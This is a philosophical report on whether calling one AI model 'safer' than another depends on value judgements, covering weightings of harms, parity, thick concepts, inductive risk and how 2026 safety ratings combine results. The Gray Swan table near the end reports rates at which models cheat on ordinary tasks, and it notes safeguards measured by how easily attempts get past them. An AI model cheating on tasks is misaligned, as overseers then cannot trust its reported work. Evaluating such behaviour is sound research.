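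The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued against even this principle. She holds that something can get worse overall by improving in one respect, because one can have too much of a good thing. Refusals seem to be an example, since a model can refuse too often. Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, reply that such examples identify the wrong respect. A latte isn't better the more milk it has, so the relevant respect is how close it comes to the ideal ratio of milk to coffee. By the same reasoning, the number of refusals is not a respect in which models are safer, though the accuracy of their refusals might be.

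This reply saves the principle, but a tester has to identify the right respects before using it. Hedden and Muñoz also consider improvements that seem too small to count, such as two mildly insightful lines added to a novel, and answer that these are still improvements.

The main weakness of dominance is that it ranks few pairs of models when the list of harms is long. If each harm were a separate coin toss between two models, one model would dominate the other half the time with two harms, but only once in 512 times with ten. Real results are less random, because a developer that takes care over one harm often takes care over others. Still, if one model does better on every harm except one, neither dominates, even if that one result was due to chance.

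Whether one model dominates another also depends on how finely the tester divides the harms. The new model beats B on self-harm conversations as a whole, but B may do better with teenagers. If it does, splitting the category into teenagers and adults removes the dominance, even though neither model's behaviour has changed.

Words like "sick" apply to someone who is sick in some respect. Sassoon tentatively extended this pattern to comparatives, so that one person is at least as sick as another if they are at least as sick in some respect. This rule works less well than dominance for ranking. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that if two people have equally bad hearts and one is worse off in every other respect, the healthier person would still count as at least as sick as the other.

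### When every acceptable weighting agrees

There is a middle way between choosing one weight and allowing any weight at all. A tester could say "safer" only when every acceptable weighting gives the same answer. In D'Ambrosio and Hedden's terms, the claim is then determinately true:

$$\text{"A is safer than B" is determinately true} \iff A \succ_a B \text{ for every admissible rule } a$$

Here $A \succ_a B$ means that rule $a$ ranks A as safer than B, and a rule is admissible if the context doesn't clearly exclude it.

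For the original A and B, the break-even weight on weapons is 6/7, or about 0.86. B is safer if every acceptable weight lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and A is safer if every acceptable weight lies between 0.9 and 0.99. If the acceptable weights run from 0.7 to 0.95, some favor A and others favor B, so the tester should assert neither. Anyone who also accepts multiplication as a way of combining harms has to check the results it gives too.

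This method can rank many pairs that dominance leaves unranked, and it never produces a cycle as long as each acceptable rule gives a consistent order. If every rule puts A above B and B above C, every rule also puts A above C.

If different weightings rank two models differently, one view is that neither model is safer and they are not equally safe either, so the ordering is partial. D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards another view, on which it is definitely true that either one model is safer or they are equally safe, but indefinite which. A buyer may not notice the difference, since on both views a tester should not call either model safer.

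One objection is that this only moves the judgement elsewhere, since somebody still has to decide which harms to test and which weightings are acceptable. Leaving a harm off the list gives it a weight of zero. A developer that wanted A to rank as safer could declare weights below 0.9 unreasonable, and one that wanted to avoid an embarrassing comparison could declare almost any weighting reasonable. "Acceptable" is also vague, so people will disagree about borderline weightings. Even Arrow described his conditions as "value judgments".

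The objection is correct, but the remaining judgement is weaker. People who could never agree on an exact weight may agree that a weapons failure is worse than two self-harm failures and less bad than five. That puts $w$ between 2/3 and 5/6, and B is safer at every weight in that range. A tester can also publish the break-even point without making any judgement about weights. "A is safer if one weapons failure matters more than six self-harm failures" follows from the test results by arithmetic, and a reader who disagrees with the tester's values can still use it.

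Not every limit on the weightings is a moral opinion, either. Someone who called A safer than B while agreeing that A was worse on every harm would seem to have misunderstood the word "safer". This reply doesn't help with the choice of harms, though, because a break-even point for weapons and self-harm gives no information about a third harm that nobody tested.

### Parity

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang compares a career in investment banking with one in interior design. Each may be better in some respects, and it may seem wrong to call either better overall or to call them equally good. She argues that they can be "on a par", which means that they are comparable and in the same neighbourhood of value, but that their relation is a fourth one, distinct from "better", "worse" and "equal".

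The usual argument against calling two such models equally safe is the small-improvement argument. If A and B were exactly equally safe, any improvement to A would make it safer than B. But if we can't decide between A and B, learning that a new version of A fails on 0.9 per cent of weapons requests instead of 1 per cent hardly helps. So they were probably not equal. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that we would react the same way if "better", "worse" and "equally good" were merely vague. The weights support this objection. The improvement moves the break-even point only from 0.857 to 0.851, so if acceptable weights run from 0.7 to 0.95, some still make A safer and others B.

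Chang also has to show that the two things are comparable at all. Her chaining argument, applied to the models, starts with a version of B so bad that it is clearly less safe than A, and therefore comparable with it. This version then improves in tiny steps until it becomes B. It seems that no tiny step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so A and B are comparable. Elson (2014) replies in *Heaps and Chains* that this reasoning exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". A similar argument would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

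Chang distinguishes parity from vagueness by asking what happens when somebody stipulates an answer. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can decide to count him as bald, and nothing remains to be found out. But if we decide to count banking as the better career, the question of how the careers compare is still open. Suppose a standards body sets the weight on weapons at 0.9, which makes A rank as safer. If "safer" was merely vague, the body has settled the matter by picking one of several permissible meanings. If A and B are on a par, the body has settled only which model people will label safer, and how the two compare is still an open question.

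Many people would feel that the question was still open. Defenders of vagueness can attribute this feeling to the high stakes, or to knowing that another body might have chosen differently. Chang replies that people also feel this way when little is at stake, as when a teacher has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. But someone who asks whether A is *really* safer may be asking whether 0.9 was the right weight to adopt, and a defender of vagueness can agree that this is a serious question.

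The two views also give different advice. Suppose a company replaces A with B, and later replaces B with a slightly worse version of A that fails on 1.2 per cent of weapons requests. It now has a model that A dominates. The first switch improves safety only if the weight on weapons is below 0.857, and the second only if it is above 0.870. No single weighting supports both, so on the vagueness view the company has made a mistake if safety was its only reason for switching. Chang holds that such a series of choices can be rational, because hard choices leave people free to change the direction of their lives. That is more persuasive for careers than for safety, where the company's customers would bear the consequences of its change of mind.

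Pairs without a ranking also call for care with the word "worse". Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto*, warns against restating dominance as "better in one respect and not worse in any other". Take four models and two kinds of harm. Let result P+ be slightly better than P, and Q+ slightly better than Q, and suppose that neither P result can be ranked against either Q result:

| Model | Harm to users | Harm to other people |
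|---|---|---|
| 1 | P+ | Q |
| 2 | P | P+ |
| 3 | Q+ | P |
| 4 | Q | Q+ |

Model 1 is safer than model 2 under the restated rule, since it is better for users and not worse for others. The same reasoning makes 2 safer than 3, 3 safer than 4, and 4 safer than 1, which is a cycle. The original wording, "at least as good", avoids the cycle because Q is not at least as good as P+.

Philosophers still disagree about whether any pair of things truly lacks a ranking. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are sympathetic to the view that every pair has one, while *Pareto for the People* (Lederman 2025) presents a new argument, developed with Jeremy Goodman, that in some pairs of possible situations, neither is at least as good as the other. Chang limits parity to comparisons that involve value, and accepts that of any two lengths, one is greater or they are equal. Two unsafe rates on the same benchmark therefore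 cannot be on a par, and two models can be on a par in safety only if "safer" is partly evaluative.

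## Whether "safe" describes, evaluates, or does both

Two testers can agree on every response in the test log and still disagree about which model is safer. If "safer" is purely descriptive, like "longer", then one of them has made a mistake or they mean different things by the word. If it is partly evaluative, they may disagree about what matters. Many philosophers think a word can both describe and evaluate.

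Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as cruelty, courage and kindness do. Cruelty is the usual example. Someone who calls a man cruel to his dog is condemning him, and is also saying that he made the dog suffer and either wanted to or did not care. Calling what he did "noisy" would only describe it. Concepts such as good and wrong are called thin because they evaluate without describing, so calling what he did "wrong" would condemn it without saying what it was.

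"Safe" seems thick too. A reviewer who calls a model safe describes it, roughly, as unlikely to do serious harm, and also recommends it in that respect. But it is hard to say exactly what makes a concept thick. Allan Gibbard suggested that a thick term "praises or condemns an action as having a certain property", but Eklund (2011) counts this among the definitions that fail. Taken literally, Gibbard's definition would exclude "safe" when it describes a bridge or an AI model, since neither is an action.

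### Whether the two parts come apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* separates two questions about thick words, which are how they combine evaluation with description and where the evaluation is located. The first question matters more here because a tester would like to measure the descriptive part of "safe" and leave the evaluation to others.

In the middle of the twentieth century, Charles Stevenson and Richard Hare thought that the descriptive part of any thick word could be separated from the evaluative part. On their view, "courageous" means something like "willing to face danger for the sake of a valued end", with approval added. The descriptive part alone determines which people the word applies to, so someone who saw nothing good in courage could still pick out the courageous people. Body mass index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the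 square of their height in metres, works this way. Doctors usually disapprove of a figure above 25, but a computer can rank people by the index using only their weights and heights, with no judgement about health.

John McDowell, Bernard Williams and Jonathan Dancy denied that thick concepts can be separated into a description and an evaluation. A surgeon may cause great pain without being cruel, while a host who mocks a guest's stammer is cruel even if the guest soon forgets it. Cruel acts may have little in common apart from being bad in a certain way. If so, someone who memorised a list of cruel acts without understanding what people object to in them would not know which new acts to add. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls this McDowell's disentangling argument. It calls views that accept the separation reductive and views that deny it non-reductive.

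A descriptive rule for "cruel" may still exist, since the argument shows only that nobody has found one. A classifier trained on enough human verdicts might sort new acts much as people do. But it would have learned from verdicts that people reached by evaluating acts, so its success wouldn't show that the evaluation was unnecessary.

"Safe" could be evaluative in two ways. Speakers may convey approval when they use the word, as they convey disapproval when they mention a high body mass index. Or they may have to make a value judgement to decide what counts as safe, and only this would make safety comparisons depend on norms.

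Some linguistic evidence suggests that "safe" differs from moral words. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz find it odd to call giving alms "a generous act for a miser", and suggest that what counts as generous depends on the speaker's moral values and not on what else is under discussion. "Safe for a motorcycle" is ordinary English, so in this respect "safe" behaves more like "tall". But the test concerns the threshold for calling something safe, and doesn't show whether people can rank two motorcycles by safety without deciding how bad different injuries are.

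### Möller's open question

Niklas Möller, who argued alongside Hansson and Peterson that safety is more than low risk, also holds that risk and safety are thick concepts. In his doctoral thesis, *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009), he uses the open question argument against attempts to define risk by probability and harm alone.

The argument comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who used it in 1903 against definitions of "good". If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, and only someone who didn't know the words would ask. But people who know both words do ask whether certain pleasures are good. Moore concluded that "good" doesn't mean "pleasant", and thought that any other factual definition would fail the same way.

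Risk analysts usually define risk as expected harm. Möller imagines two medicines. The first has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people and otherwise kills nobody, so the expected number of deaths is 10. The second has an even chance of killing 30 people and otherwise kills nobody, so the expected number is 15. By the analysts' definition, the first medicine is safer. Yet someone who understands both the arithmetic and the word "safer" can still ask whether it really is, given that it might kill a million people.

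In the thesis, Möller thinks no factual measure can capture three aspects of risk: how well anyone knows the probabilities, how the harm is distributed, and which harms to count. The first came up earlier with the barely tested model C.

To show that the distribution of harm matters, he imagines a new type of nuclear plant that protects the public even from a meltdown but exposes its maintenance staff to far more danger than any staff face today. Total expected harm falls, but it isn't obvious that the new plant is safer. Roadside cable barriers raise the same question. They save many drivers by stopping cars from leaving the road, but a motorcyclist who hits one may be worse off than with no barrier. Möller noted that Norway had banned the cables while Sweden was putting up more.

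He illustrates the question of what to count with a comparison between driving and flying in which many of the fatal car crashes are suicides. Most people would exclude the suicides when asking which is safer, although the injuries are the same as in an accident. A similar question arises if a man tricks an AI model into explaining how to make fireworks and burns his hand. If he had burned it following the model's bad advice about his barbecue, the burn would clearly count against the model. Whether the fireworks burn counts depends on how far we hold him responsible, which we can't determine from the injury.

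A familiar objection to Moore is that a question can seem open even when the definition is true. People who understood the word "water" once had to ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. In one essay of the thesis, Möller examines the theory of meaning behind this objection and argues that the theory supports his side. Safety clearly differs from water in at least one way, since chemists found out what water was by analysing samples of it, but nobody expects laboratory work to show that safety is the expected number of deaths.

 

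A more serious weakness is that a question can be open for reasons that have nothing to do with values, like the question of which of two stained shirts is dirtier. So an open question shows only that the facts already mentioned don't settle the answer. To show that values must settle it, Möller has to rely on what people disagree about in his examples. That argument is stronger, because whether it is fair to concentrate the danger on a few workers and whether a man is responsible for his own burn are both moral questions.

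A tester could also insist that her laboratory uses "risk" as a technical term for expected deaths. Möller accepts that such a definition can be perfectly clear. But people who ask which option is safer are using the ordinary word, so an answer in the technical sense doesn't answer their question.

Möller thinks some of the values people bring to a risk don't affect how large it is. Choosing to run a risk may affect whether it is acceptable, but a cigarette is no less harmful to a smoker who chose it. He makes a similar point about control. A nuclear plant that excellent staff run by hand may be less safe than an automatic one, because no human can react fast enough. Similarly, customers who approve each step an AI agent takes may feel safer without being safer, especially if they have stopped reading what they approve.

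### The argument in three premises

The case for calling safety comparisons norm-laden doesn't depend on any theory of thick concepts. It can be put in three premises:

1. To rank models by safety, one has to say what counts as harm and how bad each harm is.
2. No fact about the models settles what counts as harm or how bad it is.
3. Reasonable people settle these things differently.

The first two premises are enough to show that a ranking depends on a judgement about what matters. All three together imply that reasonable people can reach different rankings from the same test results.

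The first premise is slightly too strong. If one model dominates another, we can compare them without judging how bad each harm is, but we still have to decide which unwanted events count as harms. Möller points out that buying a losing lottery ticket is unwelcome, yet nobody would call avoiding it a matter of safety. A tester has to decide whether a rude or embarrassing answer is more like a losing ticket or an injury.

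Harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as poisoning with nerve gas, are a problem for the third premise. A ranking based on one such harm still depends on a value judgement, but readers lose little by ignoring a judgement they all share. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks values make every safety ranking arbitrary, but it stops working when a tester adds a second harm, even one that everybody condemns. Everyone agrees that a death is worse than a broken leg, but as Möller says, it isn't clear how many broken legs are as bad as a death.

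Some disagreements that seem to be about values are about facts. Two people may differ over whether a model should discuss drug doses because one expects the information to prevent overdoses and the other expects it to cause them. Both want fewer overdoses, and good evidence could lead them to agree. Psychologists have also found that many people treat exposure to a chemical as all or nothing, regardless of dose, which is a mistake about how poisons work. The third premise is true only of the disagreements that remain after people have corrected such mistakes. Disagreement over how to weigh deaths against injuries is probably one of these.

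### Counting deaths

The second premise seems to fail if "safer" means "causes fewer expected deaths", since deaths are facts. There is a good argument for this definition. If a risk recurs many times, and each occasion is independent, the average outcome will come close to the expected one, so always picking the option with fewer expected deaths will keep total deaths as low as possible in the long run. This argument is persuasive for a model that holds millions of separate conversations, but less so for a disaster that can happen only once.

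Even so, a tester has to decide how to count. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, describe what happened in coal mines between 1950 and 1970. Accidental deaths per ton of coal fell a great deal, while deaths per employee rose slightly, because each miner was producing much more coal. Invented figures make this easier to follow:

| | Miners | Coal (million tons) | Deaths | Deaths per million tons | Deaths per 1,000 miners |
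|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Later | 10,000 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

Coal mining has become safer when measured by deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous when measured by deaths per miner. A government that needs a certain amount of coal has reason to use the first measure, and a union leader has reason to use the second. An AI company faces the same choice if a new model lets each user do three times as much work, because failures per task may fall while failures per user rise.

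Kunreuther and Slovic also ask whether all deaths count equally. Some people think one plane crash that kills fifty people is worse than fifty car accidents that kill one person each. Suppose one product kills ten people who would each have lived another 8 years, and a second kills three who would each have lived another 60. The first causes more deaths, but the second takes away more years of life (180 rather than 80), so which product is safer depends on whether we count deaths or lost years.

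So the definition doesn't refute the second premise. Someone who adopts the definition has already judged that injuries and distress don't matter and that a death at 95 is as bad as a death at 25. The comparison is then factual, but no fact about the products shows that these judgements are right.

### Six energy technologies

In 1984, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and two colleagues, Watson and Hope, proposed a general method under which anyone defining risk must state how important each kind of bad consequence is. When they applied the method to six competing energy technologies, which ones came out as riskier depended on the definition. They called creating such a definition a political act, and said the right definition could change with the decision and with the person making it.

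The same deaths can lead to different safety rankings, depending on how much each death counts. In an invented example, two power plants produce the same amount of electricity. Each year the first kills 8 workers and 2 members of the public, and the second kills 2 workers and 6 members of the public. If every death counts the same, the second plant is safer, by 8 deaths to 10. If the death of a member of the public counts double, because workers accept some danger in return for wages, the first is safer, by 12 points to 14.

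*Risk*, Fischhoff's guide for a committee of the US National Research Council, describes other choices that can change a ranking. A definition that counts only one kind of harm favours technologies that do many kinds of harm over those that do a lot of that kind. Analysts also have to decide what counts as part of a technology. Much of the bitterness in past energy disputes came from disagreement over back-up power. If a wind farm needs a coal plant for calm days, an analyst can count the coal plant's victims against the wind farm or leave them out.

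He adds that fear is itself a harm, since people who worry about a hazard lose time and sleep even if no accident ever happens. Analysts who include this harm must decide whether to count the worry people actually feel or the worry they would feel if they knew the best available evidence. Counting actual worry penalises a technology for a bad reputation it may not deserve, while counting only informed worry ignores real suffering. The same choice would arise for a chatbot that frightened people without injuring anyone.

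The 1984 result shows that the definition can affect the ranking, but not that it always does. A technology that was worse in every respect would come last under any sensible definition. The result also doesn't show that all definitions are equally good. A definition that ignored the deaths of children would change the ranking too, but almost everyone would reject it.

### Whether value judgements can be objective

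Some social scientists conclude from cases like these that risk isn't real. Slovic (1999), in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, writes that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". He argues that risk assessment mixes science with judgement and with psychological, cultural and political factors. He also warns that whoever controls the definition of risk controls which option looks safest, so defining risk is "an exercise in power".

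The warning is sound, and it applies to a company that defines safety for its own products. But the conclusion about reality doesn't follow. Möller replies that estimates of oil reserves may also suffer from wishful thinking and political pressure, and nobody infers that oil isn't real. There can be facts even about things that people did invent. Money exists only because of social arrangements, but whether someone sold a car for $2,000 is still a matter of fact.

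Moral realism poses a different challenge. A realist can accept all three premises, including the premise that no fact about the models settles how bad a harm is, and add that a moral fact settles it. On this view, if two testers disagree about how many broken legs are as bad as a death, at least one of them is mistaken. McDowell and Dancy, who deny that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated, are realists of this kind. According to a summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, Möller likewise concluded in later research for the EU that risk and safety are thick concepts and that many evaluative concepts are more robust than subjective opinion.

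Still, realism gives only limited support to the view that safety rankings are measurements. It implies that there is a right way to weigh the harms, but a benchmark does not show what it is. A buyer who accepts realism has as much reason as anyone else to ask how a tester weighed the harms, because the tester may have weighed them wrongly.

### Judging by a standard and approving of it

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished two things people call value judgements. In an estimating judgement, someone says how far a thing has the features of a recognised type or ideal. In an appraising judgement, someone approves or disapproves of the ideal, or of a thing because of it. Nagel's example was anaemia. A doctor who finds that a patient has too few red blood cells by the usual medical standard is estimating, while a doctor who regards anaemia as a bad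 condition is appraising. A doctor who thought anaemia desirable could still make the same diagnosis.

This suggests a compromise about AI. Suppose a standard S lists the harms, gives each one a weight, and specifies how to recognise it. "A is safer than B by standard S" is then a factual claim, as defenders of measurement hold, and even people who think S is absurd can check it. But their critics are right that choosing S is a value judgement.

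The compromise works only if people can apply S without making further value judgments. Suppose S classes a response as unsafe if it names a chemical on a certain list and gives a quantity. Anyone can apply that standard, but it would miss clear instructions that avoided the chemical's name, and it would wrongly class a safety leaflet as unsafe. Suppose instead that the test is whether a response gives meaningful help to someone planning serious harm. That is closer to what people care about, but whoever applies it has to judge what is serious. Non-reductive philosophers would expect this difficulty. If they are right about "safe", testers who make a standard more mechanical also move it further from what the word means.

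### Mixed claims

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova thinks scientists should not try to remove such value judgements from their work. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, she defines a mixed claim as an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable depends on a value judgement. One example is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being." Psychologists can measure well-being by the balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, by how satisfied people say they are with their lives, or by strengths such as competence and a sense of meaning. Anyone who picks one of these measures takes a position, perhaps without noticing, on what makes a life go well.

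"This kind of training makes models safer" is a mixed claim if safety is norm-laden. "A is safer than B" isn't quite one, because it compares two models rather than relating two variables, but Alexandrova also allows for mixed measures.

She sees two dangers. Scientists may fail to notice the values in their results, and so lend the authority of science to a moral opinion. They may also impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. Her three rules are meant to prevent this:

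1. Bring to light the values that the methods and measures presuppose.
2. Check whether those values hold up whichever side of a disagreement one takes.
3. Consult the relevant parties.

A safety tester who took this approach would first publish the list of harms and the weight given to each. She would then check whether model A came out safer under every acceptable weighting. If it didn't, she would consult the people with the most at stake, such as people who have turned to a chatbot in a crisis or security staff who have to repair the damage after an attack.

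The third rule is the hardest to follow, because somebody has to decide who the relevant parties are. People defrauded with a model's help may never have used it, and nobody can identify them in advance. Kunreuther and Slovic favour public participation partly because the alternatives have gone badly. During the 1980s, companies built only 6 of the 81 hazardous-waste facilities they had applied to build in the United States, and states that overruled local opposition often ended up in court. Kunreuther and Slovic report that sites were easier to find when residents could investigate a proposal, negotiate terms and refuse. This is a good reason to consult people, but residents' acceptance of a site doesn't show that they judged its risks correctly.

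Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies to Alexandrova that scientists can follow Nagel and make their claims conditional. Instead of "long commutes lower well-being", they can say that if well-being means life satisfaction, long commutes lower it. Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose the definition, so this only moves the value judgement to an earlier stage. She also thinks scientists are often well placed to choose. Psychologists who have seen what institutions do to orphans have learned something about what is good for children, and leaving all values to philosophers or voters would waste that knowledge. Peters answers that it need not be wasted, because the people who choose the definitions should listen to any scientists who know something about values.

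Peters is right that the conditional claim is free of the scientists' own values. But a customer who reads "if safety means a low rate of disallowed responses, A is safer" can't conclude that A is safer without accepting the condition. People also tend to drop conditions when they repeat a claim, and headlines have little room for them. The division of labour Peters defends is easier to imagine in a university than in an AI company, where colleagues may write the definition, run the test and announce the result. Alexandrova's first rule would be useful there even if Peters is right about everything else.

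### How much evidence is enough

Values can also affect a safety claim through the amount of evidence a tester requires, which should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner made this point about declaring a drug safe. Philosophers call it the argument from inductive risk, and Heather Douglas has since revived it. Alexandrova gives the example of a drug that may cause heart attacks, where fairly little evidence can be enough to accept that it does.

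The argument can be made exact. Let $p$ be the probability that A is safer than B, given the tests. Let $L_1$ be the harm done by announcing that A is safer if it isn't, and $L_2$ the harm done by saying nothing if it is. Announcing it does less expected harm than silence when $(1-p)L_1 < pL_2$, or

$$p > \frac{L_1}{L_1 + L_2}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the tester should call A safer whenever $p$ is above 0.5. If wrongly calling A safer is ten times as bad as the other mistake, $p$ has to be above 0.91, and if it is a hundred times as bad, above 0.99. Two testers who agree that $p$ is 0.95 may therefore disagree about whether to call A safer.

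The choice also arises before any results come in. Fischhoff points out that researchers who test many chemicals on small samples will raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the chemicals that cause cancer. AI tests have a similar problem. If a model gives dangerous help on 1 request in 100, there is a 37 per cent chance that a test of 100 requests will find no failures. With 1,000 requests, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. A tester who stops at 100 requests to save money accepts a high chance of missing the danger.

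A tester who followed Jeffrey's advice would publish $p = 0.95$ and let each reader supply their own $L_1$ and $L_2$. Rudner had already argued, correctly, that anyone who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.95, and so has decided that the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. But publishing the probability still leaves more of the decision to readers than announcing only the conclusion would.

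Inductive risk also does little to distinguish "safer" from other comparatives. A chemist who says that one sample is heavier than another could be wrong too, and must decide how carefully to weigh them, yet "heavier" isn't norm-laden. Alexandrova argues that mixed claims would depend on values even if moral considerations played no part in deciding how much evidence to require. A tester who knew every response two models would ever give would face no inductive risk in comparing them, but would still have to decide which responses were harmful and how bad each was.

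## How published ratings decide which harms count

Most people who read a safety rating see only the final ranking, not the earlier choices about which harms to test and how to combine the results. Four ratings published in 2026 differ greatly in these choices. This report has already mentioned three: Gray Swan's record of test results for each hazard, FAR.AI's ranking of four models' safeguards, and the index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December. The fourth is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies.

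| Rating | What it ranks | What it covers | Who chose this | What "safer" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Models | Harms such as hacking, self-harm, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction | The company and its industry partners | Better at refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones |
| Future of Life Institute | Companies | 37 indicators, from benchmark scores to whistleblowing policies | The institute, with seven reviewers deciding how much each indicator matters | Better safety practices, in the reviewers' judgement |
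| Gray Swan | Models, one hazard at a time | Nine risk areas, including bias and manipulation | The company | Fails less often on a given hazard |
| FAR.AI | The safeguards of four models | Help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks | The nonprofit | More expensive to get past |

A model could do well in one of these ratings and badly in another without any of the testers having made a mistake.

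### The price of a refusal

Artificial Analysis combines five evaluations, one of which is adapted from *FORTRESS* (2025). For that benchmark, experts wrote harmful requests based on US and international law and paired each with a harmless request. Scale Labs, which runs a FORTRESS leaderboard, notes that other benchmarks often test over-refusal separately from attacks. When requests are paired, a model that reacts only to alarming words will refuse both and lose marks on the harmless one.

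The index then combines two percentages, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. Artificial Analysis calls its method a "refusal-weighted mean", which gives more weight to refusals because the harms are so serious. But how much more can decide which model comes first. Suppose model E refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests and answers 80 per cent of harmless ones, while model F refuses 92 per cent and answers 96 per cent. If the mean is an ordinary weighted average with a weight of $w$ on refusals, the scores are

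$$\text{E: } 98w + 80(1-w) = 80 + 18w \qquad\qquad \text{F: } 92w + 96(1-w) = 96 - 4w$$

These weights, like the two models, are invented:

| Weight on refusals | E's score | F's score | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 89.0 | 94.0 | F |
| 2/3 | 92.0 | 93.3 | F |
| 3/4 | 93.5 | 93.0 | E |
| 9/10 | 96.2 | 92.4 | E |

A weight of 2/3 makes refusals count twice as much as answers, and a weight of 3/4 makes them count three times as much. Either rating could be called "refusal-weighted", but F ranks first with one and E with the other. The two models tie at a weight of 8/11, or about 0.73.

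A weight on percentages is also hard to translate into a judgement about actual events. At the tie, refusing one percentage point more of the harmful requests counts as much as answering about 2.7 points more of the harmless ones. Suppose users send 10,000 harmless but alarming requests and 1,000 harmful ones. E gives 20 harmful answers and refuses 2,000 harmless requests, while F gives 80 harmful answers and refuses 400 harmless requests. Choosing E prevents 60 harmful answers but adds 1,600 needless refusals, so anyone who thinks the models are equally good is treating one harmful answer as being as bad as about 27 needless refusals. If there were 100 harmless requests for every harmful one instead of 10, the same weight would make one harmful answer as bad as about 267 needless refusals.

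The weight also decides whether a model could still do well by refusing everything. With an ordinary average and a weight of 0.8 on refusing harmful requests, a model that refused every request would score 80, while one that refused 70 per cent of harmful requests and answered every harmless one would score 76. A tester could avoid this with a geometric mean, which raises each percentage to a power and multiplies the results, so that a model that never answers scores zero. But a geometric mean also sets a particular trade-off between the two kinds of failure.

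Over-refusal has some bearing on safety, but how much depends on which harmless requests a model refuses. If a toddler has just swallowed some painkillers and a parent asks what dose is poisonous, a refusal could do more harm than an answer. A model that won't explain how to kill a frozen program is annoying but isn't dangerous. Because of refusals like that, one might object that the index mixes safety with usefulness and that a reader who wants to know only about danger should look at the refusal rate alone, but that rate would miss the needless refusals that are dangerous.

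The index's scores also depend on whether a model is tested alone or as part of a product. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without any separate safety classifier. It says this simulates how a motivated attacker could use each model, which is reasonable because somebody who has downloaded a model doesn't have to add a filter. But a hospital that runs an open-weight model behind a good filter will get a safer product than the score suggests, so a low score for an open-weight model is weaker evidence of the risk in the hospital's use than in a criminal's.

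### A safe company and a safe model

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. In the summer edition, Anthropic is first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta is fourth with 1.32, and the French company Mistral is last of nine with 0.33.

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about, and could weight the indicators within each domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, and averaged the six domain grades to get the overall score.

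Very little of this concerns how a model behaves. Only four indicators, all in the current harms domain, are safety benchmarks. If a reviewer gave the nine indicators in that domain equal weight, the four benchmarks would make up about 7 per cent of the overall grade. A company could raise its grade by publishing its whistleblowing policy, without changing any model. Meta received a D- for current harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C-. Meta still finished well ahead of both overall because it did better in most of the other domains.

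Grading companies makes sense because their procedures for finding and reporting problems affect future models as well as current ones, while test results cover only the model tested. But a customer who chooses a model by its maker's grade is assuming that careful companies make safe models. The index doesn't test that assumption, though it may be true on average.

The choice of indicators also reflects views that some companies openly reject. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Someone who thinks a ban would be harmful would say that endorsing the statement should lower a company's score. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

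Military use shows how much the weights matter. The institute added it as one of two new indicators in the summer edition, and reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic still had the highest grade for current harms. With equal weights, military use would account for less than 2 per cent of the overall score, so a reader who considers it the gravest harm on the list will learn little from the ranking. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) presented it as a contradiction that the "safest AI company in the world" was also answering questions about the school. The two are compatible if the grade is an average in which military use counts for very little, but few people who read "safest" would guess that the grade works this way.

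Anthropic's first place doesn't depend much on how the domains are weighted, since it leads in five of the six. Smaller differences are less reliable. OpenAI scored 2.31 (C+) in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), then 2.28 (C) in the summer edition. The institute had added the two indicators and one new reviewer in between, so the 0.03-point fall is no evidence that OpenAI became less safe.

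### Ratings without a total

Gray Swan lists each hazard separately, so it does not have to weight domains. Its front page links to 78 reports on individual models and shows no overall score. Its nine risk areas include bias, data protection and manipulation, which Artificial Analysis has left for later.

Readers can sometimes rank models from such a list without choosing any weights. The tracker's November reports give these failure rates for three models:

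| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that a single attempt will get past the model's safeguards, and the third gives the share of runs in which the model cheated on an ordinary task. In all three columns, Astra does better than Sol and Sol does better than Neon, so any positive weights on these hazards give the same order. Adding more hazards might change that order. Gray Swan has 16 results for Astra but only 8 for Neon, so about half of its Astra results can't be compared with Neon.

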